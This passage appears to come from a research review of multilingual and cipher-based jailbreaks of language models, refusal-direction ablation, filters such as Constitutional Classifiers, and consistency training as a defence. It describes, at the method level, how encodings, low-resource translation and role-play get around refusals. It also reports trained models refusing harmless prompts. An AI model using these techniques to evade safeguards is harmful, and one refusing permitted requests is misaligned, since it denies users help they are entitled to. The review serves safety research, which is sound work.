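A model may look safe because it can't understand the prompt. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited the Lao and Haitian Creole responses of ten models that could call an outside tool but didn't. All 426 audited responses from the four commercial models were refusals. Among the smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, only 65.5% of the Lao responses and 54.1% of the Haitian Creole ones were refusals. Much of the apparent caution in these small models therefore had other causes, including an inability to understand the request or answer in its language.

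Incomprehension may also explain an odd result in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Attacks on the 32-billion-weight Olmo model succeeded 24.4% of the time in Albanian and 26.8% in Belarusian, but only 2.8% in Amharic. It's more plausible that Olmo knows enough Albanian to help with harmful requests but too little Amharic than that safety training worked so much better in Amharic. If so, the danger is greatest in languages that a model can use moderately well but that its refusal training barely reached.

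The opposite mistake is to count an unhelpful answer as a success for the attacker. One of Yong and colleagues' "unclear" answers took "script", in a request about hacking, to mean the script of a play. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much this can change the results. It scored the same kind of attack, translation into low-resource languages, in three ways over 150 cases. A scorer that looks for refusal phrases counted 144 successes (96.0%), a scoring model trained for the purpose counted 94 (62.7%), and a third scorer counted 4 (2.7%). Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks tested according to the first two scorers, and the least successful according to the third.

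The researchers found the reason when they read the 50 final responses that the trained scorer had selected from Vicuna, one of the models. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, apparently treating translation as the task. Such a response contains no refusal, but it gives the user nothing that wasn't in the prompt.

A model that refuses a request in English and responds with nonsense in Guarani is consistent if the standard is equal usefulness to the asker, since neither response is useful. But this gives little reassurance, because the next version of the model may be good enough at Guarani to give a useful answer.

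### The gap in recent models

The best recent models show little or no gap between English and other widely spoken languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models on 670 prompts in English and in three other languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got a perfect 1.00 in English and across all four languages. The other 12 models averaged 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. The second figure includes the English prompts, so the model's average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49.

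National AI safety institutes have reached a similar conclusion. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), Singapore's institute led joint testing with government bodies from Europe, Asia, Africa and elsewhere, translating more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The exercise's own report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest for intellectual property. Human reviewers checked the automatic judge's verdicts and overruled those they disagreed with, most often in Japanese and Telugu.

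These results don't contradict Migone's. The official tests covered ten languages and AIR-BENCH Live covered four, while Migone concentrated on languages with very little training data.

Safety does not always decline outside English. In 22 of Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations, English had the highest rate of unsafe answers. These included all 16 Grok configurations, which averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues suspected that Grok had failed to understand the Bengali, but they classified only 2.2% of its responses as incomprehension, and correcting for these changed the rates by less than a percentage point. Under the invariance definition, this pattern is as much a failure as a decline in safety outside English, but the bypass rate can't detect it because that rate covers only requests that were answered safely in English.

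Models can also be inconsistent among well-resourced languages. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) compared verdicts on the same prompts in five European languages. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the English verdict matched the verdict in each other language about 95% of the time, but all five verdicts matched for only 89.4% of prompts. Llama 3.1 was 98.7% safe overall, but on one group of crime-related prompts, its answers were safe 96.5% of the time in German and only 55% of the time in English.

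Translated tests also leave out harmful requests that people make only in their own language. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 538 prompts written originally in Chinese to cover such requests. Four recent Chinese models gave unsafe answers to between 0.93% and 3.35% of them. This kind of test is more realistic, but it can't measure invariance without matching English prompts. Its rules also class a faithful translation of harmful text as unsafe in most settings. OpenAI's policy allows such translations, so the same response could be unsafe under one standard and acceptable under the other.

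### Whether models represent refusal in the same way across languages

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model fails to recognise harm in Khmer or recognises it and answers anyway. With open models, they can also examine the internal computations.

As a model processes a prompt, each layer of the network holds a long list of numbers, h. Researchers average these lists over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones and take the difference. The result is a direction, v, pointing from harmless towards harmful. The score of a new prompt is

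s = h · v

which is higher the further the prompt lies in the harmful direction. Adding v to the model's internal state tends to make it refuse, and removing it tends to make it comply, so the direction affects behaviour as well as reflecting the prompt.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a refusal direction from one language worked almost perfectly in other languages in which the model already refused reliably. Removing a direction found in German, Chinese or Thai made models comply with harmful prompts in nearly every language tested. But harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated outside English, and only one of the 14 languages, Yoruba, was unambiguously low-resource.

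In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir and tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Separation in the table is a silhouette score, which is 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and 0 when they overlap completely.

| Language | Harmful requests not refused (%) | Separation | Not refused after adding the English direction (%) |
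|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 0.169 | 1 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 0.046 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 0.065 | 43 |

Belarusian behaved much like English, and removing either language's direction made the model comply in the other. Removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English, and removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction didn't reliably increase compliance in any language, even its own. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. The compliance percentages include every response that isn't a refusal, even a garbled Tajik answer, so the 92.0% figure overstates the danger.

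Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, are more optimistic about what models recognise. They tested three small open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but 43.9% in low-resource ones, where they refused only 9.8% of harmless requests. Yet a direction in the models' internal representations, found using high-resource languages, still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher along this direction than a randomly chosen harmless one.

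The level of the scores changed. As an invented example, suppose a model in effect refuses any prompt scoring above 6. In English, harmful prompts average 10 and harmless ones 2, and the model refuses only the harmful ones. In Khmer, they average 5 and 0. The two kinds are still easy to tell apart, but both fall below 6, so the model answers both.

Aziz and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting the threshold. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state, calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, and used it to decide when to add the direction and when to remove it. Without retraining the model, they widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in low-resource languages from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. For two of the three models, calibrating only on high-resource languages also brought an improvement.

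The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Prompts can form loose, overlapping clusters, which gives a low silhouette score, and still fall in roughly the right order along one line. Aziz and colleagues didn't test Tajik or Bashkir, and they accept that some languages may need new learning because the separation really is weak.

Under the invariance view, a Khmer request that scores as harmful and still gets an answer is about as clear a violation as one could find. The translation kept the intent and the model represented some of the harm, but its behaviour changed. Chowdhury and colleagues found much the same with role-play. The shared direction also gives the view some practical support, since a fix made in one language has a reasonable chance of working in others that the model knows fairly well.

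The definition still requires the model to treat a request in Tajik as it treats the same request in English, but this is harder because Qwen2.5-14B barely separates harmful Tajik prompts from harmless ones. Pushing it towards refusal in Tajik would bring the refusal rate closer to the English rate, but the model would also refuse Tajik speakers' harmless requests.

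## Evidence from ciphers and other encodings

Encoding a request with a reversible code is the clearest case of a rewrite that preserves intent, because the original can be recovered exactly, whereas translation can lose the intent. But only a reader who can decode the message can recover it. If we define intent as what a request and its setting show, we also have to ask which reader they show it to.

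Let e(s) be the prompt s after encoding, and let D_M be the set of encodings that model M can decode, counting plain text as one of them. The prompts that express an intent z, as far as M can read them, are then

C_M(z) = { e(s) : s expresses z in plain text, e ∈ D_M }

If a developer releases a model that can decode more encodings, D_M grows, and so does C_M(z) for every intent z. The same happens when a model learns a low-resource language. The new model could behave exactly like the old one on every prompt the old one understood and still be less robust, because its classes also include prompts the old one did not understand.

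D_M has grown a great deal recently. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report, describes how Carter Church, an engineer with little knowledge of codebreaking, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September 2026. He expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to work from.

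These ciphers were unsolved, so nobody could give the models a key. Deciphering them is harder than reading a message in a code the user has just explained, which is closer to what jailbreak studies test. But six hours of work is very different from understanding a prompt on sight, so D_M depends on both the model's ability and how long it may work.

### Abilities that reach further than safety training

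*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes an explanation for why encoded requests can get past refusal training. Pretraining covers an enormous range of text, including text in common encodings, so a model can learn to follow encoded instructions. Safety training covers a much narrower range, probably with no encoded requests at all. The model's ability to answer then extends to encoded requests, but its refusals may not. The paper calls this mismatched generalization.

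The test used 32 harmful prompts based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of them in plain text and 34% in one common encoding. Its refusal training still had some effect, since it refused the other 66% of the encoded prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, looked safer because it answered only 3% of the encoded prompts, but 91% of its responses were unclear, mainly because it couldn't decode the prompts.

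Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data won't solve the problem and may make it worse, since each new ability needs its own safeguards. For example, GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow instructions in a simple letter-substitution cipher, but they suggested that GPT-5 might. They argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that can't decode a message can't detect that it is harmful.

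### The CipherChat study

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test, CipherChat, in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*. They sent 199 harmful requests in each of 11 areas, such as crime and insults, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in several English and Chinese encodings. A program decoded the replies and GPT-4 judged them. With the most effective English encoding, 23.7% of GPT-3.5's replies were unsafe on average, compared with 72.1% of GPT-4's. The figures for Chinese were 17.4% and 45.2%.

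The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4's greater ability, and their data support this. People checked whether 50 replies to crime-related requests in each encoding were natural and relevant. In the most effective English encoding, 48% of GPT-3.5's replies and all of GPT-4's passed. For crime, 37.2% of GPT-3.5's replies and 68.3% of GPT-4's were unsafe. If only replies that made sense could be unsafe, roughly 78% of the GPT-3.5 replies that made sense were unsafe, compared with 68% for GPT-4. The samples are too small to show which model was worse, but there is no sign that GPT-3.5 was safer once it understood the request.

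Much of the failure may have come from material in the CipherChat prompts that encouraged the models to comply, rather than from the encoding itself. When Yuan and colleagues kept such material but left every request and reply in plain language, GPT-4 still gave unsafe replies to 70.9% of the English crime requests, close to the 73.4% for the most successful real cipher in that area. The study still shows that GPT-4 could hold an unsafe conversation in code.

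### What happens to harmless requests in code

OpenAI has long since replaced both of those models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found nearly the opposite problem in four newer but small open models. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, both in plain text and in an encoding that replaces letters with similar-looking characters. All four models could read this encoding. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

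| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, plain | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 99 | 10 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 91 | 11 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 93 | 16 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 91 | 1 | 63 |

When requests were in code, Llama stopped distinguishing harmful ones from harmless ones and refused almost all of them. A test with only harmful requests would rate it as both safe and nearly invariant. Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests was only 8 points lower, but it still answered most of the harmless ones. Most studies of encoded jailbreaks can't reveal this difference because they send no harmless requests in code.

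Zhang and colleagues also separated the effect of the encoding from that of the text around it. Their test, like others of its kind, placed each encoded request in a standard template that announces the encoding. When they kept the template but left the request in plain text, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%, while Qwen's barely changed, from 11% to 12%. Most of Llama's change was therefore a reaction to the template, whereas Qwen reacted to the altered characters. The results differed with a second encoding, under which Llama regained some ability to tell harmful from harmless requests, and Mistral couldn't read the text and refused every request.

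Refusal training can carry over to encoded text. Between the first and last published training stages of Tülu 3, the gap between the model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 in encoded text. Both gaps grew by about the same amount, so encoded requests stayed about 35 points behind.

Larger models can still fail in the more familiar way, by responding unsafely to encoded harmful prompts. The Chinese-language benchmark from Yang and colleagues includes encoded versions of 269 harmful statements. The four large Chinese models mentioned earlier, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, gave unsafe responses to an average of 34.75% of these, compared with 0.93–3.35% of the plain prompts. The comparison isn't exact, because the plain set also contained questions.

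The 34.75% figure is also uncertain because responses to encoded prompts are hard to label. Of the benchmark's 465 responses labeled "disputed", 365 came from the two conditions that involve encoding. For encoded requests, 319 responses were unsafe, 607 were safe and 150 were disputed. The published rate excludes the disputed responses. Counting them all as safe would lower it to about 30%, and counting them all as unsafe would raise it to about 44%. The benchmark's strict rule on translations also covers decoding, so a model can fail just by repeating a harmful statement in plain text.

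### Whether a worse answer is the same behaviour

A model may agree to answer an encoded request and then answer it badly. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) told its human graders to try decoding encoded answers, as a real user would, and to penalise heavily any that came out as gibberish. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures the loss more precisely. Let A₀ be a model's accuracy on ordinary questions without safeguards, and A₁ its accuracy on the same questions when a jailbreak succeeds. The tax is the share of accuracy lost:

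tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

Researchers can measure this with exam questions whose answers they know, so they don't need to judge dangerous text.

The tax can be large. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy was 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer. By the formula above, those are losses of 34% and 56%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the second attack left little of the model's ability.

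More capable models lose much less accuracy under jailbreaks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to five Claude models on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The main reason seems to be that more capable models are better at decoding the text. In three of the models, how well a model decoded the text correlated strongly with how accurately it answered (r = 0.793), and Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

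Two details make the 7.7% loss less alarming. First, it includes jailbreaks without ciphers, which reduced capable models' performance very little, so the loss from ciphers alone must be higher. Second, performance fell more on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but 12.0% on a set of biology questions that mostly test recall. In a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 had to carry out a task over many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%.

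Small losses in accuracy add up over a long task. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 98% of the time in plain text and 90% of the time when the text is encoded. The chance of getting all ten steps right is 82% in plain text and 35% in encoded text. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers of the most advanced models not to rely on lost quality as a safeguard, which seems right given how quickly the loss shrinks as models improve.

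A model that answers encoded questions less well than plain ones is behaving "the same" if the standard is its decision to help, but not if the standard is its usefulness to the asker. Usefulness is a better guide to danger, but it would also count a model as less robust for making more mistakes on harmless encoded questions, which has nothing to do with safety. The difference between these two earlier standards shrinks as the loss in answer quality approaches zero.

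### The impossibility argument

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) prove in *LLM Censorship* that a filter that reads only the model's output can't decide what the output means if the user and the model can share a reversible code. According to the paper, better training can't remove this problem.

The proof assumes that the model can follow a user's instructions to transform its output by any reversible rule g. It also assumes that a forbidden text remains forbidden after the transformation if the user knows how to reverse it. For example, encrypted instructions for a crime remain forbidden when the user has the key, because the user can decrypt them. The filter has no information about which rules the user can reverse.

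Let T be the set of all texts up to some maximum length, and A the set of texts the filter allows. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the filter allows some texts and forbids others.
2. Choose an allowed text a and a forbidden text b. Some reversible rule g swaps the two and leaves every other text alone, so g(b) = a.
3. When the model outputs a, it may have started with b and applied g, and the user may know how to get b back.
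4. By the second assumption, the filter must then forbid a, which contradicts the choice of a as an allowed text.

The only filters left are those that forbid everything or allow everything:

A = ∅ or A = T

The word "rail" becomes "envy" if you move each letter thirteen places in the alphabet, so a filter that allows "rail" and forbids "envy" fails against anyone who knows to move the letters. This also matters for the intent-based definition, because a text has no fixed meaning apart from the code its reader uses. Two prompts that share an intent under one code can therefore be unrelated under another.

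The theorem is valid, but it sets a very strict standard for filters. Under step 4, a filter must block any text that might be harmful under some code, however unlikely that is. A practical filter can work with probabilities, and an ordinary answer about dog food almost certainly means what it appears to mean. The rule in step 2 is also unrealistic, because the user would already need to have the particular instructions in order to swap them for a paragraph about dog food. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a general rule that works without knowing the answer in advance. The output of such a rule often looks like nonsense, which a filter can block without decoding it.

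Several limits on models and users weaken the result further:

- *Errors by the model.* If it can't apply the rule accurately, the first assumption fails. Giving the model tools that run code can remove this limit.
- *Approved texts.* A provider can restrict users and models to inputs and outputs that it has checked in advance, but this makes the model much less useful.
- *Access control.* A provider can give trusted users more freedom and keep untrusted input away from sensitive tools, much as the verified-access programmes described earlier do.

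The most important exception to the strict result is a filter that reads the prompt together with the answer. A user who wants the model to use a particular code normally has to explain it in the conversation, where the filter can read it too. Glukhov and colleagues reply that the user could supply the encoding rule as a computer program, and no general method can work out what every possible program does. Strictly, this applies only to computers with unlimited memory, but they point out that decades of work on detecting viruses have shown the problem is hard in practice too. They didn't consider methods that read the model's internal state.

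### Filters trained on rewrites

Anthropic has since built filters that use both of these openings. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which had one filter for prompts and another for answers. The researchers wrote rules about what to allow and forbid, and had a language model generate examples from them. They then expanded the set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. These changes were meant to preserve the content, so each new version could keep the original example's label, just as a slightly altered image keeps the label of the original.

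In an automated test on chemical weapons, the model with filters refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that weren't in the training data, compared with 14% without filters. The filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

Besides using rewrites, Sharma and colleagues trained the prompt filter to block attempts to set up coded communication, or to disguise the answer so that nobody could understand it without the prompt. This departs from invariance, because the filter may block a harmless question purely because of its form. The effect on ordinary users is probably tiny, since few of them write in code, but for the same reason the 0.38-point figure doesn't show how often the filter blocks those who do.

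Later testing by Cunningham and colleagues confirmed that reading answers alone was a weakness, because attackers could get answers that looked innocent unless read beside the prompt. They replaced the prompt filter with one that reads the whole exchange as the model writes, and dropped the separate answer filter. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. The rate fell by about half, but a count of two is so small that chance could explain much of the drop.

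The final system also reads the model's internal state. A small probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check, which combines a probe with a separate filter. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used about a fortieth as much compute as the first whole-exchange filter. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Outside experts had found such a method against an intermediate version without probes, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

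Probes are a promising way to achieve the parity that Wei and colleagues called for. A model has to work out what an encoded question means to answer it, and a probe may be able to read that meaning from the model's activations without decoding the question itself. There is little direct evidence that this works for encoded requests. Zhang and colleagues used a probe to check whether their four models represented the harm in encoded requests, but withdrew the result after discovering that they had trained and tested the probe on the same items.

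Separate filters may still fail to decode messages that the models they guard can. The stronger filter in Anthropic's intermediate system was a version of Haiku 4.5, which couldn't decode some ciphers that Opus 4.5 could. Such a filter can flag a message as suspicious without decoding it, but then it has to treat a coded question about dog food the same way as one about nerve agents.

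## Whether training for consistency makes models safer

Anthropic's filters learn from rewritten examples that keep the label of the original. A developer can train the chat model itself in a similar way, often without writing any labels. If the model refuses a harmful request in plain wording, that refusal can serve as the training target for the role-play version of the request.

### Two ways to copy the model's own behaviour

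Irpan and colleagues compared two kinds of consistency training. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced to reduce biases such as sycophancy, works on the model's output:

1. Take an original prompt P and a changed version τ(P), which wraps P in a jailbreak or adds a user's mistaken opinion.
2. Have the model answer P, and save the answer y.
3. Give the model τ(P) and adjust its weights to make y more probable.

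If y₁, y₂ and so on are the successive words of the saved answer, the loss is

BCT(θ) = − Σₜ log π_θ( yₜ | τ(P), y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the target is the model's own answer to a different prompt. The loss is small if the model, given the role-play prompt, assigns a high probability to the refusal it gave to the plain request.

Activation consistency training (ACT) doesn't use the answer at all. It matches the model's internal states while it reads the two prompts. Let h_θ(l, t, P) be the list of numbers at layer l and word position t, and let θ₀ be the weights before training. The loss is

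ACT(θ) = average over l and t of ‖ h_θ(l, t, τ(P)) − h_θ₀(l, t, P) ‖²

The second term is fixed, so training can only move the states for the changed prompt towards those for the original. Matching every position made the models behave erratically, so Irpan and colleagues matched only the text that both prompts end with. When a jailbreak adds its text at the end, there is little left to match.

They first tested the idea without training. In a small model, Gemma 2 2B, they replaced the internal states for a question containing a wrong suggestion with those for the same question without the suggestion. The model then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the states in a single layer gave only 65%, which is why ACT covers all layers.

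### Fewer jailbreaks, more refusals

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues built training pairs from HarmBench and kept only those in which the model refused the original prompt and answered the jailbreak. This left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. They tested on other collections, using some jailbreak types that had appeared in training and some that had not. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in per cent. The last two columns give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered.

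| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Answered, XSTest | Answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Preference tuning on the same pairs | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but the model then refused about 27% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, up from 2%. Those prompts imitate the style of jailbreaks. After filtering, nearly every training target was a refusal, which may explain why the model refused them. A model can lower its loss on such data by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, without connecting it to the plain request inside. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless examples would fix this, and some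 milder settings reduced helpfulness less. Harmless requests in the same wrappers would be especially useful, because their targets would be ordinary answers.

The trade-off was better for some other models. BCT cut ClearHarm attack success on Gemma 3 27B from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of XSTest prompts the model answered stayed at 93.0% and the WildJailbreak share fell from 97.1% to 89.4%. ACT cut attack success on Gemma 2 27B from 71.3% to 13.5% without reducing either share, but on Gemma 3 4B it reduced attack success only from 88.8% to 72.4%. The two harmless sets contain 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

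The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well. Gemma 2 27B resisted a wrong suggestion 70.4% of the time before training, 82.4% after ACT and 80.0% after BCT. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and gained at most about three points. Gemini's score on a general knowledge test stayed close to the original 90.3% with both methods, but fell to 66.4% when the training answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. This drop supports using a model's own current answers, but the jailbreak results don't, since training on the older model's answers reduced helpfulness less than BCT did.

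Identical behaviour doesn't require identical internal states. When Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses in Gemma 3 4B, BCT brought the answers closer together while the internal states moved further apart.

### Correcting the responses a model actually gives

In BCT, the training answers are fixed in advance, so the model never practises on its own mistakes. Han and colleagues have the model write a new response to the changed prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the plain prompt and calculates how probable it would have found each word of that response. The training signal for word t is

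δₜ = log π_θ( yₜ | τ(P), y₁ … yₜ₋₁ ) − log π_θ₀( yₜ | P, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

Suppose the model in training gives "Sure" a probability of 50% as the first word of its reply to a role-play, and begins with that word. The frozen copy, which has the plain request, gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5%. Then δ is log 100, or about 4.6, and training makes "Sure" less likely. Researchers call such training on-policy because it uses responses from the current version of the model.

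Han and colleagues trained three small models on 100 harmful requests with matching role-play jailbreaks and tested them on 100 others. Before training, the fixed test jailbreaks succeeded 32–38% of the time. Afterwards they succeeded at most 4.1% of the time with BCT and 1.1% with the on-policy method.

They then trained a separate attacking model against each version and gave each attacker up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests held out from its training. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

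| Model | No consistency training | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This is a much stronger test than a fixed list because the attacker can learn from each failure. But BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b is worthless, since the model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 90.6% to 6.8%. On-policy training left that accuracy at 88.4%, but it did more harm to Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy fell from 80.8% to 59.2% in mathematics and from 57.1% to 37.9% on difficult science questions. The phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title is therefore inaccurate for Qwen3-8B.

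The comparison may also be unfair to BCT. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was ten times that of the on-policy method. Han and colleagues also trained with BCT for five to nine passes through the data, whereas Irpan and colleagues used one. BCT might have done less damage with a lower learning rate and fewer passes.

Training can make a model less sycophantic without making it noticeably more consistent. Han and colleagues measured sycophancy as how often Qwen3-8B chose the user's wrong answer, and consistency as how often it gave the same answer with and without the user's suggestion. BCT lowered sycophancy from 16.5% to 12.9% but barely changed consistency, which rose from 84.3% to 84.6%. On-policy training lowered sycophancy to 8.6% and raised consistency to 89.5%.

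### Matching other parts of the network

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested two further training targets. One is the model's attention, which determines how much each word draws on the words before it. The other is the set of values inside the feed-forward blocks, which process each word position separately. The table gives averages for five open models. "Remaining bias" is the tendency to choose an answer because the user suggested it, as a percentage of its level before training.

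| What training matches | Remaining bias (%) | Attack success, ClearHarm (%) | Attack success, JBB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 100 | 35 | 23 |
| Output (BCT) | 78 | 36 | 23 |
| Feed-forward values | 19 | 37 | 25 |
| Attention | 1.9 | 27 | 16 |

ACT reduced the remaining bias to 4%. It is missing from the table because the paper is inconsistent about whether ACT was tested on jailbreaks.

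BCT, which worked well against jailbreaks for Irpan and colleagues, had no effect here. Gemma 3 27B appears in both studies, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. Its ClearHarm attack success fell from 76.4% to 11.0% in Irpan and colleagues' study but went from 49% to 51% in Gautam and colleagues' study. Gautam and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and had just 164 suitable requests for this model, so their training may have been too weak. The test prompts also differed. Matching attention worked better on average, but it raised ClearHarm attack success on Qwen3-4B from 6% to 27%.

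Training on one kind of change can also make a model worse at handling another. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to respond calmly when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. This nearly eliminated distress-like responses but raised the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model learned to keep cooperating under pressure, which is harmful when a user is pressing for dangerous help.

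Training also changed how the same model responded to the order of information in a prompt. The researchers added biographical facts about figures such as Hitler, which can lead a model to adopt the person's views, and scored the model's answers from 0 (least safe) to 100. Training raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same facts came after.

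### How a penalty on differences can backfire

All these methods leave the original prompt's behaviour as the target and change the behaviour on the other prompt. The variance penalty described earlier treats the two alike. With R_a for the risk in the reliable form and R_o for the risk in the less reliable one, the objective was

½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_a − R_o)²

Training changes the weights, which affect both risks at once. Differentiating the objective shows that each training step moves the weights in the direction opposite to

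[ ½ − (λ/2)(R_o − R_a) ] ∇R_a + [ ½ + (λ/2)(R_o − R_a) ] ∇R_o

where ∇R is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise that risk fastest. While R_o is the larger risk, the second bracket is positive, so each step includes a push towards a lower R_o. Once λ passes the threshold given earlier, 1/(R_o − R_a), the first bracket is negative and the step also includes a push towards a higher R_a. Wang and colleagues prove that, above the threshold, some change to the weights lowers the objective, raises R_a and leaves R_o the same to a first approximation. The proof needs only that R_a can still change and that ∇R_a and ∇R_o don't lie along the same line.

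In the earlier example, R_a was 0.02 for plain requests and R_o was 0.70 for role-play. With λ = 2, the objective is 0.591. If training can't lower R_o, the objective is lowest when R_a rises to 0.20, where it is 0.575. Plain harmful requests would then succeed ten times as often as before. A model with zero risk on both would still have the lowest objective overall, but the penalty rewards raising the risk on plain requests when lowering the risk on role-play is hard.

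Wang and colleagues remove the shortcut by making the reliable form an anchor:

½(R_a + R_o) + λ( R_o − sg[R_a] )²

The stop-gradient operator, sg, tells the training software to treat R_a as a constant inside the penalty. The gradient becomes

½ ∇R_a + [ ½ + 2λ(R_o − R_a) ] ∇R_o

The coefficient of ∇R_a is now always ½, so the penalty can't reward a worse anchor. The anchor can still get worse as a side effect, because both forms depend on the same weights. If the open-ended form appears to do better than the anchor, the penalty also pushes it back down. This is useful when the model has learned to fool the judge, but harmful if the model really behaves better on the open-ended form.

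#### Results on new prompts

In these experiments, the anchors are questions that a program can mark, such as multiple-choice questions about safety. The other prompts present the same problems in open-ended forms, including jailbreak templates, and a language model judges the responses. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of safety, moral and mathematical problems, using a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. They then tested it on prompts produced by different models and procedures. The table gives the safety results, with group-level accuracy in the last column.

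| Model | Correct per prompt (%) | Correct on every version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a penalty | 73.04 | 13.73 |
| GRPO with the symmetric penalty | 62.25 | 8.82 |
| GRPO with the anchored penalty | 88.24 | 60.78 |
| GPT-5.2, for comparison | 85.05 | 26.47 |

On test prompts made the same way as the training prompts, the three trained models had group-level figures of 71.15%, 35.40% and 84.62%. The anchored penalty therefore made the most difference on unfamiliar prompts.

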